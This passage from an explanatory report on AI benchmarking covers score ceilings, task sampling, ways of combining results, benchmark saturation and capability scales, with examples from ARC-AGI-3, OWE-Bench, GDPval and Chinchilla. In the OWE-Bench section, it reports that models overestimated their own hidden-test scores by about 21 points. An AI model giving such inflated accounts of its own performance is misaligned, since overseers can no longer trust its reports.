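and any other result scores 0.

GPT-6 Astra averaged a relative quality of 0.76 without tools on the 30 problems where the reference is a published record. With code and web access, it averaged 0.998 and matched the record on 29 of them. But across the 64 problems with proven bounds, it closed only 1.6% of the gap without tools and 6.3% with them.

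No model beat any of the 30 published records, so the gap closed on those problems is zero. All the progress in these last two figures came from the other 34 problems, where the reference is the best result from Zhang's own algorithms and may be weaker than the published record. On those, Astra closed 3.0% of the gap without tools and 11.8% with them. The 6.3% therefore doesn't mean that Astra has moved that far from human knowledge towards the mathematical limit. The 0.998 also needs care, because a model with web access can look up published constructions.

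The share of the gap closed also depends on the scale and the bound. Doubling the record on the grid problem from 649 to 1,298 would close 28% of the gap on Zhang's logarithmic scale and 9% on a linear one. If 1,298 were the optimum, the true figure would be 100% on both scales. Proving a tighter bound would also increase the percentage without anyone finding a better set of points.

The answer format can limit a score even when the score itself is uncapped. Claude Opus 5.5 with tools achieved the highest overall score, 180 against Astra's 143, where 100 means matching the references on average. About 26 of the 37 points between them come from a single problem, which asks for as many code words as possible under certain conditions. Astra found 177,147 words, 9 times the reference, and Opus found 531,441, or 27 times. Opus's answer was the largest that the exam's format can express, so we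 can't tell from the score whether Opus could have found a larger code. The proven upper bound is about 370 billion words.

### Ceilings in engineering

Proofs are rarer in engineering, so test designers often have to estimate the best possible performance. Cole and colleagues used five kinds of ceiling for the 26 tasks in OWE-Bench.

| Kind of ceiling | Tasks | Example of what earns 100% |
|---|---|---|
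| Exact answer | 6 | Solving every chess puzzle |
| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | Closing 95% of the gap to a hardware limit |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | A concrete design that costs 0.37% less than the best known one |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Matching an estimate of how accurate a forecast can be |
| Target chosen by the task's authors | 2 | Meeting the target |

Only the six exact answers are certain to be optimal. A design that costs 0.37% less than the best known one might be close to the cheapest possible, or someone might find a design that costs 10% less. Claude Fable 5.2's average of 54.6% combines all five kinds, so the remaining 45.4 points are not its distance from optimal engineering. On the aircraft task, only one of the models' 112 attempts, a design by Fable, reached the ceiling, and a better aircraft would have received the same score.

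The time limit makes the remaining distance still harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable under short limits, but the lead disappears at a quarter of the full limit because the two companies' models gain differently from extra time. Each doubling of the limit adds roughly 5 points to the scores of OpenAI's models. For Anthropic's models, it adds about 2 points when the limit is very short and about 10 when it is already long. The ceilings are the same at every limit, so a low score after a few minutes may mean either that the model worked badly or that no system could have done much better in that time.

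A model would not necessarily cover the remaining distance by working longer. On five tasks, full-length runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol finished an average of 50 points below the ceilings. When Cole and colleagues had new runs continue the work for another hour on two of these tasks, the scores rose by only half a point. Large further gains may require better ideas, or some of the ceilings may be too high.

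The distance also depends on which cases the graders use. The models developed their work on a set of provided cases, and Cole and colleagues graded it on hidden ones. Among the models graded on both sets, the three strongest averaged 64 on the provided cases, 36 points below the ceiling, and 48 on the hidden ones, 52 points below it. When asked to predict their hidden scores, the models overestimated them by 21 points on average, so their own reports would not have revealed the difference.

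### Forecasts and language-model loss

Some tasks contain noise that no system can remove. Nobody can reliably predict a fair coin toss, so an optimal forecaster still makes errors.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a probability of p given the information available, a forecaster who says q has an expected score of

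(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's distance from optimal, and the second is unavoidable. For a fair coin, the unavoidable part is 0.25.

The results show only the total error, not how much of it is avoidable. Suppose an AI system's average error on a set of questions is 0.18. If the best possible forecasts would give every event a probability of 80%, the unavoidable part is 0.16 and the system is almost optimal. If they would give every event 95%, the unavoidable part is about 0.05 and most of the system's error is avoidable. Over a few questions, a forecaster who gives every event 100% can even beat the optimum by luck.

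The unavoidable part of a forecast's error also depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know. An event that looks like a coin toss to the public may be almost certain to someone with inside information. OWE-Bench includes forecasts of storm surges, air pollution and chemical reactions, and most of its forecasting ceilings come from a model or reference solution. Such a ceiling shows what one good method achieved with the information available, so a better method might beat it.

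Language models face the same problem when they predict text. Developers measure a model's loss, the average of −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how much by fitting the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the results of several hundred training runs. N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only E, the irreducible loss, remains. They estimated E at 1.69. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the original paper, found that the published formula fitted it poorly, and estimated E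 at 1.82.

Putting each team's constants into the formula gives two answers for Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Distance from the irreducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |

The two formulas differ by only 2% on Chinchilla's loss, but the second puts Chinchilla 36% closer to the limit. No one can observe the irreducible loss, E, directly, so a small change in the fitted curve can shift the estimate a lot. E also depends on the text, how developers split it into tokens, and the type of model. A different type of model might achieve a loss below E, which would mean E was not the true optimum for that text.

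### Human results as a reference

When nobody knows the optimum, evaluators often compare AI systems with humans. In 2015 DeepMind tested a program called DQN on 49 Atari video games and scored it on a scale where random play was 0% and a professional games tester was 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gave DQN a human-normalised score of 1,327%.

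Breakout has a maximum score of 864 points because the game contains only two walls of bricks, and human experts have cleared both. DQN scored 13 times as high as the human tester, but that was only 46% of the way from random play to the maximum.

Most Atari games have no such obvious maximum. In 2019 Marin Toromanoff and colleagues proposed comparing programs with human world records instead of with a tester's scores, and found that leading programs scored far below the records in most games. A world record is a more demanding reference, but it is only the best score people have achieved so far.

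Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced the optimality gap in 2021. The evaluator chooses a target, counts any higher score as equal to it, and averages the shortfalls. Suppose a program's human-normalised score is 1,327% in one game and 40% in another. The plain average is 684%, which hides the weakness in the second game. With a target of 100%, the shortfalls are 0 and 60 points, so the optimality gap is 30 points. With a target of 200%, it is 80 points. Despite its name, the measure depends on the chosen target, not the optimum. DQN's gap in Breakout is zero with either target, even though it earned less than half the available points.

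### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, contains 135 small video games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The benchmark measures how economically a player learns, by counting the actions it takes to finish each level. If the human baseline is h actions and an AI system takes a, the system's score for the level is

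(h/a)²

A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns at most 15 extra percentage points per level. Later levels count for more, and a game's total cannot exceed 100%. Reasoning and using software tools don't count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means matching the baseline on every level of every game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median player because, on at least one level, a lucky early choice could set a standard that good play alone could not meet. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

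The median covers only people who finished the level, and many did not. In one of the public games, 2 of the 14 people who tried it completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. A system that scored 60% would therefore do better than the average tester but still be well short of "human level" as the benchmark defines it.

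The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, also has a large effect on the score. GPT-6 Astra's best scores in September 2026 were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one suited to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The same model was therefore either 37.3 or 0.1 points from the ceiling, depending on the harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the second kind of harness.

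Older models show the same effect. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by preserving its reasoning and condensing its history. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 95% with the same model by having it write each game's rules as a program, test them and use the program to plan (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). These results are weaker evidence about how the model would handle unfamiliar games, because the public games are easier and harness designers can study them. But they show that the low scores were not a fixed limit of the model.

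Even a score of 99.9% does not measure how far a system is from optimal. At its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A future system that used half as many actions as Astra would gain almost nothing on the official score.

For a small level, a computer can map every state of the game and find the shortest route to the goal. But a newcomer has to use some actions to learn what the controls do, so the best possible average performance again depends on weights, in this case the weight given to each possible set of rules.

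### What "superhuman" leaves out

GPT-6 Astra is better than humans by ARC-AGI-3's measure, which uses the median of the people who finished each level. This comparison does not show whether Astra would beat the best player on each level, or someone who had practised similar games for a month. Other comparisons may be more demanding, such as the employee standard that GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet in Hong's tests.

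The comparison can also depend on which resource is counted. In September 2026 Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player in actions but much less efficient in money. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, roughly 27 times as much as a person. ARC Prize adds that most of the testers' fee pays for their time, and that the electricity needed to match a brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

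Anyone who calls a system superhuman therefore needs to state the task, the people it outperformed, and the resources each side used. The claim needs fewer qualifications for chess than for most tasks, because the best programs easily beat every human player.

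## Which tasks to count and how to combine them

Some chess endgames have a known optimum, but most claims about AI cover many tasks. Someone has to choose the tasks, weight them, and combine the results. The combined figure is easy to interpret if the tasks are a sample from a population of tasks that people care about. Researchers disagree about whether such a population exists for AI capability.

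### Sampling from a population of tasks

Suppose a law firm wants to know how well an AI system summarises contracts. It has a list of the 10,000 contracts it handled last year, so it can draw 200 at random and ask lawyers to grade the summaries. If 160 of the 200 are good, the system would probably do well on between 74% and 86% of the full list. The calculation works because the list defines the population and every contract had the same chance of selection.

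Nobody has a list of everything an AI system might do. Legg and Hutter's measure uses all computable environments instead, but the weight it gives each environment depends on the choice of reference machine.

Evaluators often calculate a margin of error anyway. Cole and colleagues give Claude Fable 5.2's average of 54.6% on OWE-Bench a 95% interval of 46.2% to 63.0%, based on how much its scores vary from task to task. With that variation, they would need about 460 tasks instead of 26 to get within two points either way. The calculation also assumes the 26 tasks were drawn at random, but reviewers chose the ones they considered best from roughly 400 that had passed the automated checks. The interval therefore applies to engineering tasks that this company's experts would propose and its reviewers would accept, which may differ a good deal from engineering in general.

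Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, start with a model's expected performance on a task drawn from an "environment", meaning a set of tasks with a probability for each. They consider this average inadequate by itself, because two models could have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They propose sorting the tasks by difficulty and recording how the success rate falls as difficulty rises, which they expect to allow stable comparisons even when the mix of tasks changes.

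Sorting tasks by difficulty gives more information, but the tasks still need weights. The success rate at each level is an average over the tasks at that level, and a model that writes good contracts may fail at equally difficult drawings. The curve of success rate against difficulty is stable only if tasks of equal difficulty are interchangeable.

The wording of a benchmark question is also a sample. Jo and Wilson point out that a question could have many natural wordings, and that benchmark designers usually write just one. If a model is sensitive to wording, its score depends on which wording the designers happened to choose as well as on the questions.

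### How test designers choose tasks

Most benchmark designers don't try to sample tasks at random. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, say designers usually pick questions of varied difficulty that have a clear answer someone can check. This probably makes AI systems look better than they are at work in general, since developers can more easily train a system on tasks a computer can grade.

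Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI rather than to compare AI with people. They tested models on Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they apply to staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This is a narrow population of tasks, all from one research organisation, but they are real work.

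Other designers choose questions because current models fail them. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 graduate-level questions released in early 2025. The organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The first models tested on the finished exam were therefore bound to score badly, even though models of the time scored above 90% on other popular tests. Designers also choose the mix of subjects. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so the total score is a poor measure of skill at writing or customer service.

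Filtering out questions that a model can answer also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model will score 0% on the new test and the second about 90%.

To limit this bias, Cole and colleagues checked the difficulty of their tasks with four models from two companies: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They did not use Claude Fable 5.2, so this filter may explain part of its ten-point lead over Astra. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because they rejected a task only if it was too easy for a model.

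A third reason to choose a question is that it separates models well. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested what this does to rankings. They had results from about 100 small open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions in several languages. They kept the half of the questions that a given IRT model rated most informative, then compared the models' ranking on that half with their ranking on the full test. For models that had played no part in the selection, the correlations were:

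| Basis for choosing questions | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.95 | 0.69 |

On general knowledge, choosing the questions that seemed to separate models best changed the ranking noticeably. Each general-knowledge subset had only about 33 questions, so the estimates of how well questions separate models may have been poor. The choice of questions mattered much less in mathematics, where each subset had about 125.

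Filtering for easily graded tasks tends to raise scores, while filtering for tasks that models fail lowers them. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a score for the wider population of tasks without knowing the size of each effect.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used a similar method to build a test of simple questions. They began with social-media posts about AI models making elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

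A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain, easy for people, and surprising for a model to fail. Each qualifying question became the basis for a family of four similar ones, and the exam has 544 questions in 136 families.

The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 86%. Weaker models did much worse by this stricter standard, and one scored 19%.

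The two figures differ because an average over single tries doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose one model always fails the same 3 questions out of 100, while another has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try. Both score 97% on single tries. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first still scores 97%, but the second scores about 89%. A person who checks every answer might not care about this difference, but a company that runs a model unattended could plan around the first model's mistakes and not the second's.

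The 97% and 86% figures probably understate how reliable AI models are at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues discarded questions that none of the five models ever got wrong. For example, if only one simple question in ten would pass this filter and the best models always answered the other nine correctly, their consistent success rate over all simple questions would be about 98.6%. The exam is better evidence that models which do advanced mathematics still fail some easy tasks, because showing that such failures exist doesn't require a random sample.

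### Two samples of paid work

Paid work looks like a more promising population of tasks, since governments and online marketplaces keep lists of it. Two benchmarks from 2025 sampled from such lists in different ways.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote tasks based on their own work and matched them to a US government database of what each occupation involves.

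For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and removed 21 that were unsuitable for a standard test. They then paid freelancers for samples of past projects, including the client's instructions and the finished work, and got a few projects from other sources.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
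| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Average human working time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video, audio, data analysis |
| Work left out | Manual work, private software, communication with other people | Physical work, human interaction, results that take time to judge |
| What counts as success | Experts rate the AI's work as good as a professional's, or better | Evaluators rate the AI's work as good as a professional's, or better |
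| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The standards of success are similar, so most of the 45-point gap probably comes from the tasks and conditions. GDPval tasks are shorter, and their instructions include all the necessary background. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less background. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval tests the kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, whereas their own projects are complete jobs. Someone who read only one of these papers could have concluded that AI had nearly matched professionals, or that it could do almost none of their work.

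Since then, the best Remote Labor Index score had risen to 16.1% by July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newest models automate substantially more freelance work than their predecessors. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 新智元, gives scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

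The July comparison wasn't quite even. Fable had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other two had up to $50. US export controls also interrupted Fable's run after 218 of the 240 projects, though it would still have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the figures for December 2026 are probably higher.

Neither benchmark weights tasks exactly as the economy does. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, so an occupation with a million workers counts no more than one with a hundred thousand. The Remote Labor Index's headline score counts every project equally, though project prices vary and can exceed $10,000.

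Mazeika and colleagues also report the total value of the projects that an AI system completes. The median project cost $200, and all the projects together cost about $144,000. Two systems could therefore both have an automation rate of 50%, but one that completed only the cheaper half would earn at most about a sixth of the money, while one that completed only the more expensive half would earn at least five sixths. An employer would need the automation rate to estimate how many requests AI could handle, and the total value to estimate how much of the budget it could replace.

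The two benchmarks show that it's possible to sample, if imperfectly, from a defined population of work. But jobs are a poor population for measuring distance from optimal capability, because they consist of tasks people can already do and leave out anything only a better system could do.

### How combining scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose two AI systems process images and documents. System A handles 10 images or 40 documents a minute, and system B handles 20 of either. An evaluator who wants one number might divide each speed by a reference system's speed on the same task, then average the ratios. Either system could serve as the reference.

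| Method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw speeds | 25 | 20 | A |
| Average after dividing by A's speeds | 1 | 1.25 | B |
| Average after dividing by B's speeds | 1.25 | 1 | A |
| Geometric mean of raw speeds | 20 | 20 | Tie |

With A as the reference, B is twice as fast on images and half as fast on documents, so B averages 1.25 and A scores 1. With B as the reference, A averages 1.25 because it is twice as fast on documents and half as fast on images. The reference system scores lower in both cases because doubling a speed adds 1 to the total, while halving it subtracts only 0.5.

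The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Dividing both systems' scores by a reference system's scores changes their geometric means by the same factor, so they tie whichever system is the reference. For this reason, Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean in 1986 for comparing computers.

The geometric mean is zero if the score on any task is zero, and it requires scores with a meaningful zero point. Suppose A scores 10 and 40 on two tests and B scores 20 and 20, so both have a geometric mean of 20, but guessing alone earns 5 marks on each test. Subtracting those marks leaves A with 5 and 35 and B with 15 and 15, and B now leads with a geometric mean of 15 to A's 13.2.

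The ceilings in a normalised score have the same effect as the reference system. Suppose both baselines are zero.

| Ceilings for images and documents | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 20 and 80 | 50% | 62.5% |

Raising a task's ceiling makes each gain on that task a smaller share of the distance to the ceiling, so the task's results count for less in the average. If nobody knows the optimum for each task, an evaluator's guesses about the ceilings can determine which system appears closer to optimal overall.

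### Combining rankings

An evaluator can avoid comparing scores on different tasks by using only how the AI systems rank on each task. This resembles an election in which the tasks are voters and the systems are candidates.

A known flaw of such elections is that removing a losing system can change the winner. Suppose systems A, B and C take five tests. Three tests rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B's average place is 1.6 and A's is 1.8, so B wins. Now remove C, which did worse than B on every test. A's average place becomes 1.4 and B's stays at 1.6, so A wins, though neither system's results have changed.

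The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. If there are at least three candidates, no method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking from any combination of votes.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the result does too.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.
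- No single voter decides every comparison.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied this theorem to AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the models' ranking varies from task to task, and its stability by how little the final ranking moves after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding weak models. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were less stable.

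A benchmark that tests very varied abilities gives a less dependable overall ranking. If every task ranks the models in the same order, irrelevant changes can't affect the overall ranking, but one task would have been enough. If the rankings differ a lot between tasks, the benchmark covers a wider range of abilities, but small changes can decide which model comes first.

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use nothing but the order of the candidates, so it doesn't rule out averaging raw scores, though averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth a point on another. Methods that use only the order can still work if the votes follow certain patterns. For example, majority voting gives a consistent ranking when the candidates lie on a single line, the number of voters is odd, and each voter prefers candidates closer to their own favourite point on the line. *Beyond Arrow* (2026)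 looks for similar ways to make benchmarks with several criteria workable.

### Saturated benchmarks

The tasks in use also change as AI improves, because designers replace benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, while those compiled by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the questions private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

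They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. The saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with chance and close to 0 if it is large. They called a benchmark highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7.

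The standard error normally shrinks as a test gets longer. By that rule, benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions, as some of these have, would almost never count as saturated, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead, which has a large effect. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%.

| Number of questions used to calculate chance | Saturation index | Category |
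|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.998 | Very high |
| 100 (the square root) | 0.78 | High |
| 10,000 (the actual number) | Almost 0 | Very low |

When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with the actual number, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but its count of 29 depends heavily on the formula.

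A benchmark can be saturated even if AI hasn't mastered it. The index uses only the gap between models' scores, so five models that all score about 30% can produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and expect that better models' scores may separate again.

Replacing benchmarks also affects how much headroom AI appears to have. Esposito and Zhang point out that as models improve, designers have to write harder questions to distinguish the best ones. If difficulty always keeps pace with the best model's ability, that model will score about 50% on the newest benchmark, however capable it becomes. The gap to a perfect score on the newest benchmarks can therefore stay constant while models improve rapidly on any fixed set of tasks.

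### Starting from a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should say what they mean by capability before they choose questions or calculate an average. In some fields this is straightforward, because the system's purpose determines both the population to test it on and the scoring rule. A program that detects a rare disease, for example, should find the people who have it and avoid false alarms among those who don't. The percentage of correct answers would be a misleading score, because a program that told everyone they were healthy would almost always be right.

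General-purpose models have no single purpose of this kind, so evaluators need an assumption about how skills produce answers. One family of theories treats each skill as something a system either has or lacks. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction. Suppose a model with the necessary skills errs 5% of the time, and one without them guesses correctly 10% of the time. A model that can add but not subtract should then get such sums right 10% of the time. If either skill were enough to solve a question, it should get that question right 95% of the time.

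Such a theory is only as good as its list of skills, and there is no agreed list for AI. Jo and Wilson don't consider any theory best for every purpose. They want evaluators to publish their assumptions on a standard card, so that others can see what the score depends on.

This would clarify disagreements without settling them. Two evaluators could fill in the card honestly, one with GDPval's tasks and one with freelance projects, and still report very different distances from human performance.

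### When the choice of tasks matters little

Supporters of a single scale can reply that scores on different benchmarks are so strongly correlated that the exact choice hardly matters. The reply has a mathematical basis. Suppose every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and two evaluators each average the results of K different tests, with none in common. The correlation between their averages is

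r / (r + (1 − r)/K)

With five tests each, the two averages correlate at 0.95 if r is 0.8, at 0.83 if r is 0.5, and at 0.56 if r is 0.2. When r is high, evaluators who choose entirely different tests will still rank most systems in nearly the same order.

The argument works for new tests only if they correlate with the old ones as strongly as the old ones do with each other. This is reasonable to assume for another test of the same kind, but not for every test. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, for example, found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI's puzzles weren't always the ones people preferred on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

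The choice also matters less when one system leads everywhere. OWE-Bench covers four areas: software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in all four, so it stays first under any weighting of them. Second place does depend on the weights, because Claude Opus 5.5 is second in software, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in machine learning, and GPT-6 Astra in the other two. Fable's lead is less secure if the weights can vary by task, since it beat Astra on only 16 of the 26 tasks.

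Even a perfect correlation wouldn't determine the distance from a ceiling. Astra scored 57.3% in physical engineering and 35.7% in scientific computing, so it is 43 points short of the ceiling in the first area and 64 points short in the second. An evaluator who counts only these two areas can report any distance between 43 and 64 points by changing the weights.

A similar problem arose when the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI judges could replace the human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, 新智元 reports. The AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly, but they overestimated the success rate of GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. Their results could have been used to choose between the two models, but would have badly misled anyone estimating how much freelance work AI can do.

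## Whether equal steps on a capability scale are equal gains

A ranking is enough to choose between two AI models, but not to support claims that progress has doubled in speed, that one release was a bigger advance than another, or that a system is halfway to the optimum. Those claims compare differences in capability, so they require an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal gains in capability.

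The two best-known measures of AI progress show different patterns of growth over the same years. The top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise roughly along straight lines, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the two graphs show much the same data with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures AI capability itself.

### Two steps from a score to capability

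According to Lewis, people draw conclusions from a test in two steps. They go from the score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering written mathematics questions, and then from that to what they want to know about, such as skill at mathematics.

Both steps usually preserve order. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably the better mathematician, and this inference needs only a positive correlation at each step. But the scores don't justify concluding that the first student is 50% better at mathematics, which would require the relationship at each step to be almost as exact as a law of nature.

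Equal steps on a capability scale are sometimes equal gains, as when the test and the ability are nearly the same thing. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Running speed also helps footballers, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

The second step can distort scores in opposite directions for different jobs, so the same ten-point rise can be a large gain or a trivial one. An autopilot that makes the right correction 99% of the time is useless, so almost all its value comes from the last fraction of a percentage point. A system that makes a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts could already transform a field, and further gains in its success rate might matter less.

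### How the assumed curve sets the intervals

For the first step, IRT assumes a link function, the curve that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into an expected score. The ECI uses the logistic curve, so the size of a gain depends on how much it multiplies the odds of success. Scores of 20%, 50%, 80% and 94% on one benchmark are evenly spaced on this scale, because each step multiplies the odds by four.

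A different curve would give different distances. Suppose three AI models score 50%, 90% and 99% on a benchmark. The table shows the gain from 90% to 99% as a multiple of the gain from 50% to 90%.

| Assumed curve | Gain from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.09 |
| Normal (the cumulative bell curve) | 0.82 |
| Complementary log-log (an asymmetric curve) | 0.58 |
| Cauchy (a curve that approaches 0% and 100% very slowly) | 9.3 |

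All four curves put the models in the same order and fit the three scores perfectly, so the results on this benchmark can't show which model made the bigger advance.

The effect on the ECI is smaller because the index combines benchmarks of many difficulties. Most models have middling scores on some of them, where the curves differ least. Lewis accepts that another link function would change the gaps between particular models but not the broad trend. As evidence, Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which removes all information about the size of the gaps, and found that the ranks and the original values correlated at about 0.97.

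This is a fair defence of the index against the charge that the logistic curve determines everything, but it is poor evidence that the intervals are real, because ranks are a bad measure of speed. If a company holds back its next model for six months, the top rank goes up by one when the model is released, but it would go up by 100 if the company released 100 small upgrades on the way to the same model.

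Lewis sees a similar problem in how designers keep writing new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on the newest benchmarks could keep rising at the same rate. Researchers can use IRT to distinguish this from steady progress only if they assume that the curve relating ability to score has the same shape on every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. Lewis doubts this assumption and finds that some real benchmarks fit the S-shaped curve better than others.

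### What the Rasch model buys

In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, because all the slopes are equal. The ECI lacks this property because its slopes vary. With Epoch AI's published slopes, ten more ECI points multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

To get the Rasch model's uniform unit, evaluators would have to keep only benchmarks that discriminate equally. Each step on the resulting scale would multiply the odds of a correct answer on those benchmarks by the same factor, but equal steps would not necessarily be equal gains in capability. An AI model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but few people would call it 1,000 times as good at programming.

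Even the Rasch model leaves a choice of scale. Write S for e^θ, where θ is the model's ability, and Q for e^d, where d is the question's difficulty. The chance of a right answer is then

P = S / (S + Q)

The same model can be written in terms of S = e^θ, which is a ratio scale because doubling S doubles the odds of a correct answer on every question. Three AI models with θ equal to 0, 1 and 2 have S equal to 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The two gains are equal in θ, but in S the second is 2.7 times as large as the first. We can't use test results to choose between the scales, because both give the same predictions.

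### What remains without the curve

In 1971, the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken introduced a method that doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve. Mokken scaling assumes only that a more able test-taker is at least as likely as a less able one to answer each question correctly, so each question can have its own rising curve.

These assumptions are much easier to believe, but they establish only the order of the abilities. In any set of abilities and curves that fits the results, we can cube every ability, so that 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 8 and 27, and stretch every question's curve to match, without changing any test-taker's predicted chance of success on any question. The same is true of any other transformation that preserves the order.

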